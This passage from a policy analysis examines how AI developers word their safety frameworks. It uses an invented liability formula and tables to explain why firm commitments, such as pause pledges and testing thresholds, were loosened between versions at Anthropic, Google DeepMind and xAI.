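A safety framework contains many separate promises, and a developer can be firm about one and vague about another. The firm-rule formula therefore applies to each promise on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer saves 2 units in a dispute over a promise it kept (B) and loses an extra 6 units in a dispute over a promise it broke (C). C is larger because a plaintiff can get the developer's own text into evidence more easily than the developer can. A firm promise pays only if

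q > 6 / (2 + 6) = 0.75

The developer must expect to have kept the promise in more than three quarters of the disputes about it. If the promise also brings a side gain (G) of 1, perhaps from accidents it prevents, the threshold falls:

q > (6 − 1) / (2 + 6) = 0.625

The shares in this table are also invented:

| Promise | Share of disputes in which the developer kept it | Firm wording pays if G is 0 | Firm wording pays if G is 1 |
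|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report on schedule | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Have outsiders test each model before release | 70% | No | Yes |
| Pause training until safeguards are ready | 40% | No | No |

A pause also costs money whether or not anybody sues, because competitors keep training, so G can be negative. If the cost averages 4 units per dispute, the threshold becomes (6 + 4) / (2 + 6), or 1.25, which is impossible to meet because the share of kept promises can't exceed 1. Even with C at zero, the threshold is 4 / 2, or 2. A developer could therefore drop a pledge to pause even if nobody could sue over it, so dropping one is weak evidence that the developer feared liability.

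### Five predictions

| Prediction | Medical evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will adopt disclaimers and softer titles before they weaken duties | Radiologists changed their standard's title twice and added a disclaimer, but made some duties stricter | Low to moderate |
| Developers will make a trigger vaguer if outsiders can easily prove a breach | Plaintiffs turned a 30-minute capability into a deadline, but obstetricians kept the number | Moderate |
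| Developers will write firm rules where an insurer or a statute rewards them | Insurers cut premiums for anesthesiologists who followed strict rules, while Maine's committees mostly copied existing texts | High for insurers, low for statutes |
| Developers will write texts about what plaintiffs must prove | Pathologists and obstetricians wrote such criteria | Moderate, once large lawsuits arrive |
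| A safe harbor that few developers can use will have little effect | Researchers found one use of Maine's defense by the end of 1997 | High for the number of suits, low for the money at stake |

The prediction about disclaimers is less certain for developers than for medical societies, because a disclaimer would not remove a large developer's duty under SB 53 to comply with its framework, and a company can weaken its promises without a vote of members.

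The prediction about safe harbors depends on whether one counts suits or money. If twelve developers each faced two serious suits a year and a safe harbor covered 4 percent of them, the upper estimate for Maine's guidelines, it would apply about once a year. But if that one suit concerned a billion-dollar disaster, the protection could be worth more than everything Maine's physicians gained from theirs. No developer has a comparable safe harbor yet, so nobody can check this prediction.

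### Wording in the 2025 frameworks

Much of the wording was already loose in 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks. They gave "we may consider" fewer points than "we will", and found discretionary wording in most of the commitments to pause. Executives usually kept the power to make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders, for example, could accept whatever risk remained after safeguards, and could decide without the advisory group that reviews the safety evidence.

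Promises about security were much firmer. Amazon got the best score for protecting a model from theft, 74 percent, for naming the encryption standards it uses. The best score for safeguards against misuse was 40 percent, and the median for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. The anesthesia society likewise wrote firm rules for what most of its members already did. Companies have secured computer systems for decades and can expect to keep such promises. This pattern does not support the prediction about rewards, because no insurer is known to have offered a discount for firm wording.

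Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised evaluations every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. In the formula, q is close to 1 for a company that never expects to build a dangerous model, so it can promise almost anything about one. Six other companies had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not published any, leaving plaintiffs nothing to quote.

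The scores are limited evidence. A developer could score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Because the criteria rewarded firm wording, a low score shows that a framework is loosely worded but not why.

### How the frameworks changed between versions

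AI developers usually chose soft titles such as "framework" and "policy" from the start, so they had no "standard" to rename. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has kept the title Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 while changing the duties in it, which is nearly the opposite of what the radiologists did. Anthropic made eight revisions in under three years, while the radiologists took 34 years to make as many.

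The prediction about triggers does better. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 while Stelling and colleagues were scoring it, and they compared the two:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |
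| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Updating the safety argument for a model | The company "will" update it | The company "may" update it if it considers this necessary |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

As the liability account predicts, the new wording makes it harder for an outsider to check the framework against a measured rate or ask whether a named council has met. But a company might also drop a number because nobody could measure it, or drop a council's name because it expected to reorganize. Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for these changes, so we can't tell from the texts alone which explanation is right.

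The clearest match is xAI, which makes the Grok models. Its February 2025 draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for cyberattack skills in tests. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that xAI "may notify" them, and dropped a commitment to let outside testers probe its safeguards. If the thresholds had stayed, anyone with the test results could have argued that Grok 4 had crossed one. xAI may instead have removed them because it thought they were badly placed, but it did not explain the change.

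OpenAI's revision fits the prediction less well. An early version of its Preparedness Framework set up a team effort to find new categories of risk and described its existing list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such process in the later version. A plaintiff would have trouble proving that a company had failed to look for unknown risks, so fear of an easily proved breach is a poor explanation for its absence. The cost of the work is a more likely explanation. Comparing framework versions would also miss changes like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where OpenAI narrowed a rule by explaining it in the model's safety report.

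### Anthropic's small breaches

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) published a list of cases in which it had not fully met its own policy. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to allow a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous.

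The same month, Anthropic loosened the requirements it had missed. It extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect results. It concluded that it needed "more flexibility" and a better way to track compliance. As the formula predicts, the requirements it loosened were the ones an outsider could most easily have checked against a calendar or a number.

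The explanation is less clear. As far as the published account shows, nobody outside the company had caught these breaches, and a company worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to disclose them voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives practical reasons in its list of past changes. The three-month schedule had pushed staff to test often instead of improving the tests, and the company did not think anyone could yet predict the right margin with confidence.

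A change in May 2025 looks more awkward. Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state, from the threats that its stricter security standard had to withstand. The company argued that insider theft mattered little for the dangers in question, because a flaw that let many users get around a model's safeguards was more likely than theft. The argument may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first activated it.

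Since then, some of Anthropic's triggers have become more exact. Version 3.0, from February 2026, set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that this could be read as doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and that it meant progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, adds an example in which a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better methods, and a year of doubled progress brings an 81-fold gain. The threshold also applies if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

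The threshold for new biological or chemical weapons changed too. In February it covered AI that could "significantly help" moderately funded teams with expert support. By July, the model had to replace the work of specialists of whom perhaps only hundreds exist. The July threshold is more precise but probably harder for a model to reach. However, it includes weapons about as bad as COVID-19, while the February text concerned far worse ones. The added detail fits the formula, because Anthropic gives up less by being precise now that crossing a threshold no longer obliges it to pause regardless of its competitors.

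### A separate document for the law

At least one developer, Anthropic, keeps its legal compliance separate from its main safety policy. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such a plan. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" and explains in it that the company addresses the specific legal definitions in SB 53 and similar laws through "separate compliance frameworks".

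A developer with two documents can put ambitious goals in one and enforceable duties in the other. In the formula, most of C then comes from the legal text and most of G from the voluntary one. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the compliance document. A medical society can't separate goals from duties this way, since a plaintiff may cite whatever it publishes. A plaintiff suing Anthropic for negligence could still cite both documents, and California could argue that the voluntary policy is part of the company's framework.

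Anthropic says the split keeps the policy focused on the dangers it considers most serious, which is an ordinary reason. Using plain meanings in one document and statutory definitions in the other is also normal legal practice. The split is therefore weak evidence for the prediction about defensive texts. An industry document on how outsiders must prove that a model caused a disaster would be closer to the pathologists' guidelines, but no developer appears to have published one.

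Some frameworks contain clauses that a defense lawyer could use to contest causation. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already create. Both clauses are meant to guide release decisions, but a defendant could use the same reasoning to argue that the attacker would have succeeded with a rival's model. Such clauses also judge a developer by what others in its industry do, and the tugboat case rejected that standard as a defense.

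### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If safeguards fell behind, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer. By May 2025, however, the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass the same threshold, as long as Anthropic also told the public how large the overall risk was.

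Anthropic replaced the pledge on February 24, 2026. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it leads in developing a highly capable model, and that promise lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and it must then delay until it matches them. To prove a breach, a plaintiff would need to know what Anthropic knew about its rivals.

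That change would suit a company that feared lawsuits, but Anthropic's stated reasons are different. Anthropic (2026) gives three:

- It could not tell whether some models had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.
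- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the government action that the company had hoped for did not come.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) "currently not possible".

The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. None of these reasons concerns liability, so the change does not confirm the liability account. But the omission is only weak evidence against that account, since a lawyer would advise any company not to write that it had weakened a promise for fear of being sued. The timing also suggests that liability may have played a part, because the new policy took effect less than eight weeks after SB 53.

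Several other facts suggest that liability was not the main cause. If the compliance document is Anthropic's framework under SB 53, removing the pledge from the other document did not change its duties under that law. Anthropic had also endorsed the bill, including its monetary penalties for developers that break their own commitments. And under the new policy, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Those reports could be very useful to a plaintiff. Kierans and colleagues would answer that such records can also protect a company, just as documentation reduced uncertainty about liability in aviation software. But a company looking only for protection would not promise to publish unfavorable findings.

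The cost of an open-ended pause can explain the change even if lawsuits played no part. The new text also resembles the invented table, in that it uses firm wording for reports, internal review and an annual outside check of procedures, but makes the decision to stop depend on conditions that the company judges. The goals in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic promises to publicly grade its progress towards them.

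The decision may also harm other developers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless. If customers, employees and regulators discount every new promise, a developer's side gain from making one shrinks. In the worked example, losing a side gain of 1 raises the threshold from 0.625 back to 0.75, and a developer that would have promised outside testing no longer has reason to.

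### Is flexible wording right for a young field?

Anthropic's experience with its testing schedule is a good argument for flexible wording. A fixed rule can lead staff to spend their time on whatever it measures. Testing methods also go out of date, and a test chosen in advance may miss a new danger or raise an alarm over a harmless model. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar failure in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where critical problems persisted even though procedures were formally correct. On this view, frameworks are mainly a way for companies to learn, and words such as "may" accurately reflect how little anybody knows. Fixed thresholds could also put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore them.

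Immature science is a good explanation for vague thresholds and tests, but it should not explain vague promises about who makes decisions, because companies in other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. If it did explain the vagueness, the typical framework would be much firmer on governance than on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues found median scores of 20 percent for governance and 17 percent for risk analysis. Eight of the twelve developers scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. A framework that combined the best governance promises from all twelve would score 75 percent, compared with 39 percent for risk analysis, so developers could have copied firmer governance promises from one another.

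A developer can also leave the method open while committing to a date, a decision-maker and what it will tell the public. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy, with a record of the changes, on or before the day it takes effect, which is sooner than SB 53 requires. Such a record lets outsiders see a change and judge the reasons, which they could not do when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, though it doesn't stop a company from weakening its rules.

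The anesthesiologists first encouraged pulse oximeters and later required them. An AI developer could likewise write that it "may" adopt a safeguard it does not yet know how to build, and state in the same sentence what evidence would change "may" to "will".
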